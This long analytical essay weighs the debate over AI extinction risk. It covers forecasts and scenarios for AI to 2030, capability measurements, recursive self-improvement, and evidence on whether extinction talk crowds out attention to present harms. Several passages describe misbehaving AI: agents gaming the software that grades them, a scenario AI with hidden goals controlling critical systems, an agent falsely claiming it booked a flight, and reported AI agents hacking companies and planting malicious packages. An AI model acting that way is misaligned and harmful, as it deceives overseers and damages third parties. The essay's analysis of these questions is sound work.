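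Someone who warns about AI, such as Yudkowsky, can be entirely honest and still produce the effects that critics complain about. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, a piece in Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that warnings about AI's enormous power have made the technology more attractive to Pete Hegseth, who runs the American defence department.

A speaker's motive does not settle whether the warning is true. A locksmith who says that a lock is easy to pick may want to sell a new one, but his customer can ask him to pick it. Most people have no such test for superintelligence and must rely partly on trust, so it is sensible to discount what Altman says and listen more closely to Hinton. The same caution applies to people who play the danger down. Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta when he said that current problems deserved full attention, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who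 co-wrote the Noema essay on distraction, is a vice president at Google. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the philosophical reply, works for the Future of Life Institute.

Critics who call the risk of extinction a distraction can't set the forecasts aside altogether, because how much attention the risk deserves depends partly on how likely it is. Richards and colleagues recognise this, and argue that a superintelligent system would need people to run its power stations and make its chips, which would give people many chances to intervene. Their comparison with asteroids works only if the probability of extinction is very low. Someone who accepted Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would conclude that governments had been neglecting the risk in favour of almost everything else.

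## Whether the period before superintelligence will be long

People who call extinction a distraction usually think superintelligence is far off, if it is coming at all, while people who fear extinction mostly expect superintelligence soon. They therefore disagree about how much attention extinction deserves partly because they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive.

*The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum addressed to animal-welfare campaigners, argues that only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows, because it hits a natural limit or because people choose to stop it, or superintelligent AI makes the world unrecognisable, with digital minds and nanotechnology. The post rules out a world that has transformative AI and still has factory farms. It allows for an intermediate future, since a slowdown could last for decades, but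 not the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which AI keeps improving and life stays familiar.

People also disagree about what counts as long. If superintelligence arrived in 2034, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong, but it would have taken about seven years longer than in *AI 2027*.

### What planners consider possible by 2030

Officials have to plan without knowing who is right, and several bodies have written scenarios to help them. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD. They reviewed evidence up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio, and extended existing trends to put numbers on each. The table gives their figures for coding tasks, measured by how long a task would take a human expert.

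| Scenario | What the best AI can do in 2030 | Coding tasks it completes at least half the time | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much the same as in 2025, with a lot of human help | 4 hours | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Well-defined computer work that takes a person hours or days | 2 days | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
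| Progress continues | Many digital projects that take a person about a month | 24 days | Computer chips, which doubled in power about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks | More than a month | DNA sequencing, which got cheaper at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues include superintelligence only as a "speculative" variant of the fastest scenario, and they assign no probabilities. The experts' own expectations for 2030 fit the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, though some thought superintelligence was plausible by then and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Nine experts are too few to settle much, and all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was possible.

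The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures. The method dates from 2023, when the office and more than 70 experts chose five major uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes. Of the 32 possible combinations, the office discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office made job losses a sixth uncertainty and rewrote every scenario. It left out any action by the British government, so that officials could test their policies against the scenarios, and it didn't estimate how likely each one was.

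In the scenarios "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code by 2030, but people are still better at open-ended work such as setting goals and negotiating. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of what a remote worker does. "Take-Off" is the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task. It does so from 2029, and by then it has hidden goals and controls critical systems.

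The most useful scenarios to compare are those with similar AI capability, because they show that someone could know exactly what AI could do in 2030 and still not know what had happened to work. In "Slow Burn", caution and legal liability keep AI's role small. In "Open Frontier", equally capable AI spreads much further because cheap models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best. Firms in "Augmented Growth" keep people involved in most tasks and create many new jobs, while firms in "Transformation Economy" replace workers and the profits mostly go abroad.

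None of the British scenarios includes a real stall in AI progress. Even their lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026. By contrast, the OECD paper, which used evidence from eight months earlier, included a halt in progress as a serious possibility.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios with two endings each. CFG based the scenarios on whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly or progress flattens out, and whether a single developer dominates or several compete. It gives no probabilities for them but calls a future without disruption unlikely, because even existing AI would change work and culture if enough people used it.

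In the "Plateau" scenario, companies run out of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. In 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on one last enormous training run. In one ending, the result is disappointing, AI shares collapse, and people spend the next few years learning to use existing AI better. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model within four months, and hackers are soon using versions of it without safeguards. A plateau could therefore end with a single experiment, and a few years of slow progress would be weak evidence that many more will follow.

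Events have already differed from that story, in which funding for giant data centres becomes scarce around the start of 2026. The Government Office for Science reports that the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, while revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew several-fold each year.

All these scenarios concentrate on the years to 2030, so they offer limited evidence about whether the wait will be long. If superintelligence does not exist in 2030, it could arrive in 2033 or might never arrive.

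### Measured capability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete on its own about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. According to the Government Office for Science, the figure for leading models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling roughly every three months.

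Hobbs and colleagues had assumed a doubling every seven months. Their figure for a stall, 4 hours, is twice the level when they wrote, and leading models had reached three times that figure by the month the paper came out. The paper's longer figures seem to use 24-hour days, because two hours doubling every seven months comes to about 500 hours, or 21 days, by mid-2030. If so, models would reach the slow scenario's two days in the spring of 2027, three years early, even if they improved only at the old seven-month pace.

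This is a serious problem for the two slower scenarios, but it affects only one of their indicators. AI has improved unusually fast in software, partly because a computer can check whether code works. When the OECD paper came out, the equivalent figure for operating an ordinary computer was about a minute and a half.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard. The paper reports that when the best systems could complete coding tasks of about two hours at that rate, GPT-5, released in 2025, could complete tasks of only 26 minutes at an 80% success rate. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, so they can't reliably show whether models have passed the slow scenario's two days.

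### Measured use

ChatGPT's weekly users have also increased quickly, from about 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million by late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. But someone who asks for a soup recipe counts the same as an accountant who has handed over most of her bookkeeping, so the figure measures what Narayanan and Kapoor call deployment much better than it measures diffusion.

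Users may not notice when a model gets better. GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a hard mathematics competition for American school pupils, while its predecessor, GPT-4o, had scored 42%. Yet users didn't prefer GPT-5 in blind comparisons on a popular ranking site. Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted suggested that most people never ask questions that would reveal the difference. Users also disliked GPT-5's colder tone.

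Tests of AI tend to leave out the parts of a job that aren't clearly defined. In one benchmark, professionals compared AI's work with human work on tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing and industrial engineering, and rated the AI's work at least as good 47.6% of the time. That is close to parity, but someone had already specified each task precisely, and specifying the task is often the hardest part of a professional's work. A nurse, for example, has to work out what is wrong with a patient before there is a well-defined task to do.

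The need to wait for results can also slow progress. The number of AI-discovered molecules in clinical trials rose from zero in 2014 to 67 in 2023. These molecules have done at least as well in trials as the industry's historical average, but patients still have to take each drug long enough for researchers to find out whether it works.

Slow adoption is weak evidence that superintelligence is far away. The company in *AI 2027* uses its best systems mainly for its own research, so hospitals and courts could change little until very late in the story. High test scores are likewise weak evidence that superintelligence is close, because a system can pass every test and still be unable to run a research programme. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be used more, and that law or culture could prevent this.

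Adoption affects how long the period before superintelligence lasts because it influences investment in AI. The cost of computing power for the largest training runs rose about 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million in 2025 would cost about $17 billion in 2030. If customers find little use for the products, investors may refuse to fund such runs. Both "Slow Burn" and "Plateau" include a slump in AI investment.

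Electricity could become a limit at about the same time. Estimates cited by Hobbs and colleagues suggest that by 2030 companies could train a model with 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4. The training run might need 6 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 20 that all American data centres together used. After that, the supply of electricity is likely to hold growth back. If superintelligence mainly needs more computing power, the next few years are the most dangerous (or promising) ones, and if it doesn't arrive then, it might take considerably longer. If it needs a new idea instead, 2030 has no special importance.

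### Whether AI research can accelerate itself

The period before superintelligence is most likely to be short if AI starts doing the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, predicts that AI able to meaningfully replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months.

How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on how much of the human work it replaces. If AI could instantly do half the work in a 100-day project, the project would take 50 days and finish twice as fast. If it could do 80 days' worth, the remaining work would still take 20 days, so the project would finish five times as fast. If it could do everything, no human step would be left to slow the project down. A company could therefore automate most of its research and see only moderate acceleration, then see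 far more when it automates the rest.

AI already helps with this work. Hobbs and colleagues report that software developers use it widely, that it has improved some algorithms used to develop AI, and that it produces data for training other models to reason. There is also a lot left to improve. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was the most important invention in that period but accounted for little more than a tenth of the gain. The rest came from many smaller ideas, and a large number of AI systems doing research might be good at finding more.

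On the other side, a randomised trial found that AI assistants didn't make expert programmers more productive on work they knew well, although other studies found gains. The trial is at least a year old, and METR's figures suggest that today's systems are very different. The more durable objections concern what happens after AI gets good at research. Ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments also need chips, and making researchers faster doesn't increase the supply of chips.

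Researchers disagree about how much the shortage of chips matters. One analysis cited in the OECD paper found that the most important recent inventions bring little benefit in small models and large gains in big ones. If so, testing a promising idea takes a big share of a data centre, and a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Another analysis concludes that limited computing power wouldn't dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms. This may be the most important technical disagreement about how long the period before superintelligence will last, and AI companies could help settle it by publishing the results of their own experiments.

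Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI can match people at everything only by learning from use in the real world, much as self-driving cars did, and that this limits the speed of progress. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that there are strict "speed limits" of this kind. A reader of a later exchange between the two groups objected that the world is already full of sensors and of people using AI, so the necessary experience might not take long to collect. This objection seems right for office software but less so for surgery.

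### What both sides expect

In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, sets out what they agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three *AI 2027* authors. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

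The text uses "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, only faster and cheaper. This is a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until it meets that standard, and that the result wouldn't be normal if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They accept each other's conclusions to a surprising extent, and mostly disagree about which of the two situations the world is in.

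Forecasts of when strong AGI will arrive differ widely. When Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published *AI 2027* in April 2025, their median forecasts were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By late 2025, their medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which roughly means they expect no strong AGI before 2075.

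These are forecasts of strong AGI, and superintelligence would come later, though *AI 2027* predicts it would follow very quickly. Five people who have written famous essays on the subject aren't a representative sample. But they have argued with each other at length and their forecasts still range from 2030 to beyond 2075, which is a good reason to distrust any single date.

The two groups expect much the same things before 2029. They thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on all the usual benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, even on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzles. That prediction already looks good. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% with additional software features that OpenAI had designed.

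Both groups also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. An AI agent might make mistakes a human travel agent wouldn't, such as getting lost on the airline's website, failing to book anything, and then claiming that it had. They agree that the world in early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs, although the *AI 2027* group agreed "only barely".

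This makes a lot of everyday evidence useless for choosing between them. A record benchmark score doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected such scores, and an agent that botches a simple errand doesn't refute *AI 2027*. People on both sides regularly post such stories online as proof.

### Limits on growth

Even if superintelligence came early, the world might change slowly. In his October 2025 essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama responds to predictions that AI will raise economic growth to 10, 15 or even 20% a year, when 2–3% counts as substantial today. He thinks these predictions misjudge what limits growth. Humanity already has more brainpower than at any time in history, but to grow, economies have to build things, which takes resources, repeated experiments and political agreement.

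He argues that the planet can't support eight billion people at an American standard of living, and that at 10% growth the largest economies would soon run out of land, water and energy. An economy that grows by 10% a year is 17 times larger after 30 years. He would plainly be right if every extra dollar took as much land and energy as a dollar does now, but growth measures value, and a cure for dementia would be worth an enormous amount while using hardly any land. The objection is stronger against the 200-fold growth in *AI 2040*, since its robots need metal and power. Even there, it implies that growth has to end at some level but doesn't establish what that level is.

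Fukuyama also claims that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how real objects behave, so inventors will always have to build something, watch it fail and try again. This is too strong, because in the same essay he praises AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes that scientists used to work out in laboratories. AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory results, so it didn't make experiments unnecessary, but it has saved people from doing many more. Better simulation could greatly reduce the number of failed prototypes without eliminating them.

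Fukuyama's best example is politics. An engineer from OpenAI told an audience that AGI would bring clean drinking water to cities in poor countries. Persuasion's *AI Can't Deal With the Real World* explains that Fukuyama has spent a decade teaching cases about why Hyderabad and Dhaka struggle to supply water even though they know how to build a water system. Residents don't want higher bills, unions fear for their members' jobs, and shopkeepers don't want anyone digging up the street. Armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices.

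Fukuyama concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand all this and still be unable to overcome it. His argument is convincing for a machine that only gives advice, but a cleverer invention might avoid the politics altogether. A cheap household purifier, for example, wouldn't need the finance minister's approval. Mobile phones similarly reached many villages that had waited years for a landline.

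Fukuyama's argument is a good reason to doubt promises of sudden abundance, but it makes a long wait for superintelligence more likely only where the limits he describes also slow the building of AI itself, as the time it takes to get permission for a power station does. Most of those limits would apply after superintelligence arrived, and he says he can't judge whether it is possible. A world with superintelligence in a few data centres and 3% economic growth would no longer be an intermediate future, and those systems could be dangerous well before they fixed anybody's water supply.

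### Observations that would favour each side

The joint text in Asterisk calls for measurements that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives. Its authors were working on some, and their disagreements already suggest what to look for.

| What to watch | Favours a short wait | Favours a long wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over nearly all of a company's AI research | Progress becomes several times faster and keeps accelerating | Progress speeds up a little, then chips, data or experiments hold it back |
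| AI starts an unfamiliar job | It learns from a few examples, as a good new employee would | It needs long practice in each kind of workplace |
| AI reaches the top score on tests of a profession's work | Employers need far fewer people soon afterwards | Employers need about as many people years later |
| Rare but absurd mistakes | Developers eliminate them by about 2035 | They persist well beyond that |

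The research row matters most, because Narayanan and Kapoor have said they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, but it is also easy to misread. A reader of the joint text asked about a world in which AI handles 60–70% of AI research and people still supply the original ideas. If the human part took as long as before, progress would be about 2.5 to 3.3 times faster. This speedup would feel dramatic inside the company, and both sides could claim that it fitted their view.

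According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan offered a simpler test. He would change his mind significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Those two years are nearly over, but the test as reported doesn't specify how often the assistant may fail, so two people could use the same product and disagree about whether it had passed.

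The public might not see the most important evidence in time. A company that had automated its research would have commercial reasons to keep that secret, and outsiders might still be arguing about flight bookings while the company's progress accelerated. Both groups think a secret acceleration would be dangerous and want governments to watch for one.

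## Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

A few researchers have tried to find out whether talk of extinction leaves less room for other worries about AI. The argument that such talk is a distraction depends on what they find. This question is easier to investigate than when superintelligence will arrive, which nobody can check today.

Talk of extinction could crowd out other concerns in a person's mind, a newspaper or a parliament. Someone who reads an article about extinction might then worry less about biased hiring software. An editor might drop a story about the software to make room for the article, or a committee might hold all its hearings on extinction and none on the software. One of these can happen without the others, because a reader can worry about both dangers at once, while a front page has only one lead story.

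Critics also claim that the two extremes already dominate the debate, a complaint that predates the current alarm. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, reports interviews with experts who thought popular stories had polarised opinion about AI, and that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from pressing problems.

### What the news covered until late 2024

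The largest count of news coverage doesn't support the claim that extinction dominates. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on English-language articles about AI that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find articles that reported at least one negative effect of AI and to summarise each effect. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

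| Kind of risk | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Invasions of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, carbon emissions |

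Economic harms such as job losses appeared in about a quarter of the articles, and discrimination appeared in 13%, nearly twice the share for existential risk (an article could count in several categories). News readers in these years would have read far more about the harms that critics want discussed than about extinction.

The environment is the exception, since existential risk got almost four times as much coverage. This fits Emily Bender's complaint that frightening claims distract from environmental damage. Right-leaning outlets also mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles versus 6.8%) and the environment less often (0.7% versus 2.4%). This pattern would appear if existential risk crowded out environmental coverage, but it would also appear if right-leaning outlets had little interest in carbon emissions whatever else was in the news, which may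 be the case.

The count has serious gaps. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders, so Allaham and colleagues kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. They dropped six others, including one for risks related to structure and power. An article about a few companies controlling AI would probably have gone in that category, so the count provides little evidence about whether the press neglected one of the main intermediate futures. The study also recorded only negative effects, so it would leave out an article promising that superintelligence will cure every disease. It therefore tests only half of the claim about two extremes.

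The researchers couldn't read about three-quarters of the articles they had selected because of paywalls and missing pages. They also gave a front-page story the same weight as a short item with few readers. If a few extinction stories were unusually prominent, the 7.2% figure understates the public attention they got.

The share also depends on how researchers define the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a follow-up on six countries, used a different list of risks, which groups extinction with ordinary malfunctions. This category appeared in 20% of American articles. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about failures such as chatbot safeguards that are easy to break, while right-leaning ones wrote more about AI that might annihilate humanity. The 20% figure therefore greatly overstates the share for extinction alone.

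In the United States, the most common category was socioeconomic and environmental harm, at 37.3%. Right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, which appeared in 43.1% of their articles. Some of that coverage accused the government of using AI to push a left-wing agenda, so coverage of extinction was competing for space with quite different complaints. The follow-up covers the same period and uses the same news database as the larger study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

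In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) also describe a more varied debate. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed AI professionals. People argued about how developers create AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. The argument about speed comes closest to a choice between salvation and extinction, but people can want slower development for other reasons, such as worry about their jobs.

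### September 2026

All these studies end in 2024, nearly two years before extinction became a leading news story. News coverage began to surge on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone before 2030. Evan Hubinger agreed with him in a public reply, where he gave his estimate of more than 10%. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, both men also said that current models could not cause extinction.

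Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views. Within a week, the evening news programmes on ABC and NBC were leading with the danger. Bonilla (2026) complained about this in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, published on NewsBusters, a partisan American site that monitors the media. He had a reason to make the coverage sound hysterical, but it is easy to check which story led a national broadcast.

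Media well beyond the United States covered the story. Kommersant's press review *Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества* quotes commentary from The Wall Street Journal, Der Spiegel and The Times of London. Der Spiegel's columnist wrote that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed the warnings as an attempt to gain publicity through fear. By the end of the month, a columnist claimed in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that almost every news website and cable show had covered the story.

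This is good evidence of a surge, but it doesn't show how large the surge was, and no count comparable to the earlier ones seems to exist yet. The claim that extinction dominates the news was wrong for 2022 to 2024 but may have been right for a few weeks in September 2026.

Critics revived the distraction argument almost immediately. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. The Los Angeles Times columnist likewise said that such warnings distract from environmental damage and lost jobs, though much of his column is about whether AI could kill everyone. He may have had little choice, since he wanted to calm readers' fears of extinction.

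The newsletter Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* describes a different pair of extremes, which it argues were the only opinions reaching the public: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are just marketing. People who disagree about whether to believe Coxon are still talking about Coxon, and, as in Entman's example of the debate before the Gulf War, they can argue fiercely while leaving out most other subjects.

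However, the surge also drew attention to harm that had already happened. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* lists break-ins by AI agents over a single summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also hacked other companies, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a site that supplies code to much of the software industry. Researchers who uncovered the RubyGems attack said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages. Writers used these incidents, which had real victims, as evidence about extinction, so the usual contrast between present harms and a speculative future doesn't fit this coverage well.

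Some reporters also discussed other dangers. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, Broad and Metz wrote about Coxon's warning alongside pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. They quoted the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who was far more worried about an escaped virus than an escaped AI.

A future count would need to distinguish a subject's share of the news from the number of articles about it. Suppose a newspaper normally publishes 100 articles a month on the risks of AI, with 7 about extinction and 13 about discrimination. During a scare it publishes 40 about extinction and as many as before about the other risks. Discrimination falls from 13% of the total to just under 10%, but readers still get 13 articles about it. The scare has crowded out discrimination only if that number falls, say to 8. It could also rise to 16, if editors who have hired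 an AI reporter want more stories from her.

### An experiment on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested directly whether headlines about extinction make people less worried about other harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

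Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential threats, a second only about immediate harms and a third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would respond to the content rather than differences in the writing.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. To rate "capability", they judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that this question mixed up two things, so in later experiments they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

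The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms matters more for the distraction argument. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
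|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few results will look significant by luck, so they also applied a stricter test that allows for this. Only the +0.18 in the first experiment clearly passed. That result goes against the distraction argument, because people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. Perhaps any alarming article makes AI seem more powerful.

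The only result that favours the argument is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, the same measure rose slightly. The third is the better test because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, while those in the second rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Still, the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. The second experiment was also the only one with British participants, who may have reacted differently.

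The paper's title, which says that these narratives "do not distract", therefore slightly overstates the results. The text claims that there isn't "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes is also more careful than the title in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

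The third experiment found no significant effect, but that doesn't rule out a very slight one. Calculations from the published figures suggest that five headlines about extinction lowered readers' ratings of the likelihood or impact of immediate harms by at most about 0.2 points out of ten in the minutes afterwards.

In all groups, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and the immediate harms as more likely. They thought the two would be about equally significant if they happened, which is surprising given that existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps people give similar scores near the top of a ten-point scale to losing their job and to human extinction.

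### What one reading can't show

Critics such as Richards and Agüera y Arcas base their version of the argument on scarcity, but participants who rated dangers could give every one nine out of ten. They didn't have to choose between them, as an editor has to choose a lead story or a minister has to choose which bill to introduce first. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks in the first two experiments, which comes closer to a real trade-off, but their main test of the distraction argument relies on ratings.

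By February 2024, after the extinction statement and a year of news about ChatGPT, even the control group had probably seen plenty of coverage of AI. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five more headlines. If earlier coverage had reduced concern about discrimination equally in every group, comparing the groups would not reveal it.

Years of coverage can also influence people indirectly, through those around them. A legislator may see extinction in the news every week, hear about it from constituents and colleagues, and conclude that this is what a serious politician should discuss. A young researcher may notice which projects get funded and choose her subject accordingly. This could happen even if no single article changed anyone's mind about hiring software. To test this, researchers would have to follow newsrooms or committees over time, ideally comparing similar ones with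 different levels of exposure to the warnings.

Even so, the experiment is the best available evidence on whether frightening stories push other worries out of people's minds, as critics sometimes imply, and it indicates that they don't. Critics who want to keep the argument now have to show that the crowding out happens in institutions.

### Which warnings make people act

People may believe a warning about extinction and still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025 to test which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

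They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Each person therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different alternatives. Because this method forces people to choose, it usefully complements ratings.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about inequality and mental health also did poorly, though one message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the mental health score.

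Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but their results are more mixed. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The scores are relative, so a message can come last and still persuade some people. The winning theme may not lead to much action, because people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

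The researchers have an interest in the outcome. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to raise public concern about AI, and the others work for a campaign agency and the Centre for Future Generations. They say they want to mobilise the public. But they also call extinction a logically well-supported danger, so the result doesn't confirm their own fears.

Critics of extinction talk say it takes attention from present harms. Some people who fear extinction propose almost the reverse, which is to use concern about present harms to reduce the risk of extinction. Because the public responds badly to warnings about extinction, they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, and hope the resulting pressure will produce rules that also reduce the larger danger. A parent who joined such a campaign to protect her daughter from a chatbot might reasonably want to know about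 its other aims.

The test also took place almost a year before Coxon resigned. His warning reached a huge audience, so people evidently will read about extinction sometimes. It helped that he had worked for the companies he accused and could describe real break-ins, while the messages in the test were short and weren't attributed to anyone in particular.

### What people fear, and what they want

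Opinion polls on extinction can look alarming or reassuring depending on the question. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control.

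That can be consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that participants thought existential harm less likely than immediate harm, because a person can consider both likely but one more likely than the other. The questions also differ. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the next ten years, so someone who thinks AI might destroy humanity in 2150 could reasonably give a low answer to their question and a high answer to the other.

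The belief that AI will destroy humanity also seems to take up little of people's attention. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Asked to rank important problems, respondents put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others. When asked specifically about AI, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Because respondents ranked AI as a whole below climate change and unemployment, fear of extinction can hardly have crowded out those concerns by mid-2025.

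These surveys are less informative about what people want instead, because none of the questions described above offered a choice between futures, such as capable tools under human control, a ten-year delay or a race to superintelligence. Someone who fears extinction might choose any of these, including the race if she thinks her own country would handle superintelligence best.

The answers suggest that many people hold a mixture of views that neither extreme describes. In the YouGov poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so many people must both use the technology gladly and think it may destroy humanity. A 2025 European Union survey, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, found that more than 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively, while 84% said that such technology must be carefully managed. Nearly anyone can agree to careful management,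 from a campaigner for Tool AI to a company that wants to manage itself, so although the survey seems to show support for something in the middle, a government can't use the 84% to decide which rules to write.

In the Seismic survey, 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

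### Money and political time

Crowding out is most plausible for grants and political meetings, which are limited in a way that worry isn't. The early signs from 2023 were mixed. After the extinction statement in May 2023, some organisations that work on present harms received larger grants. The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. It also increased its yearly funding for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute.

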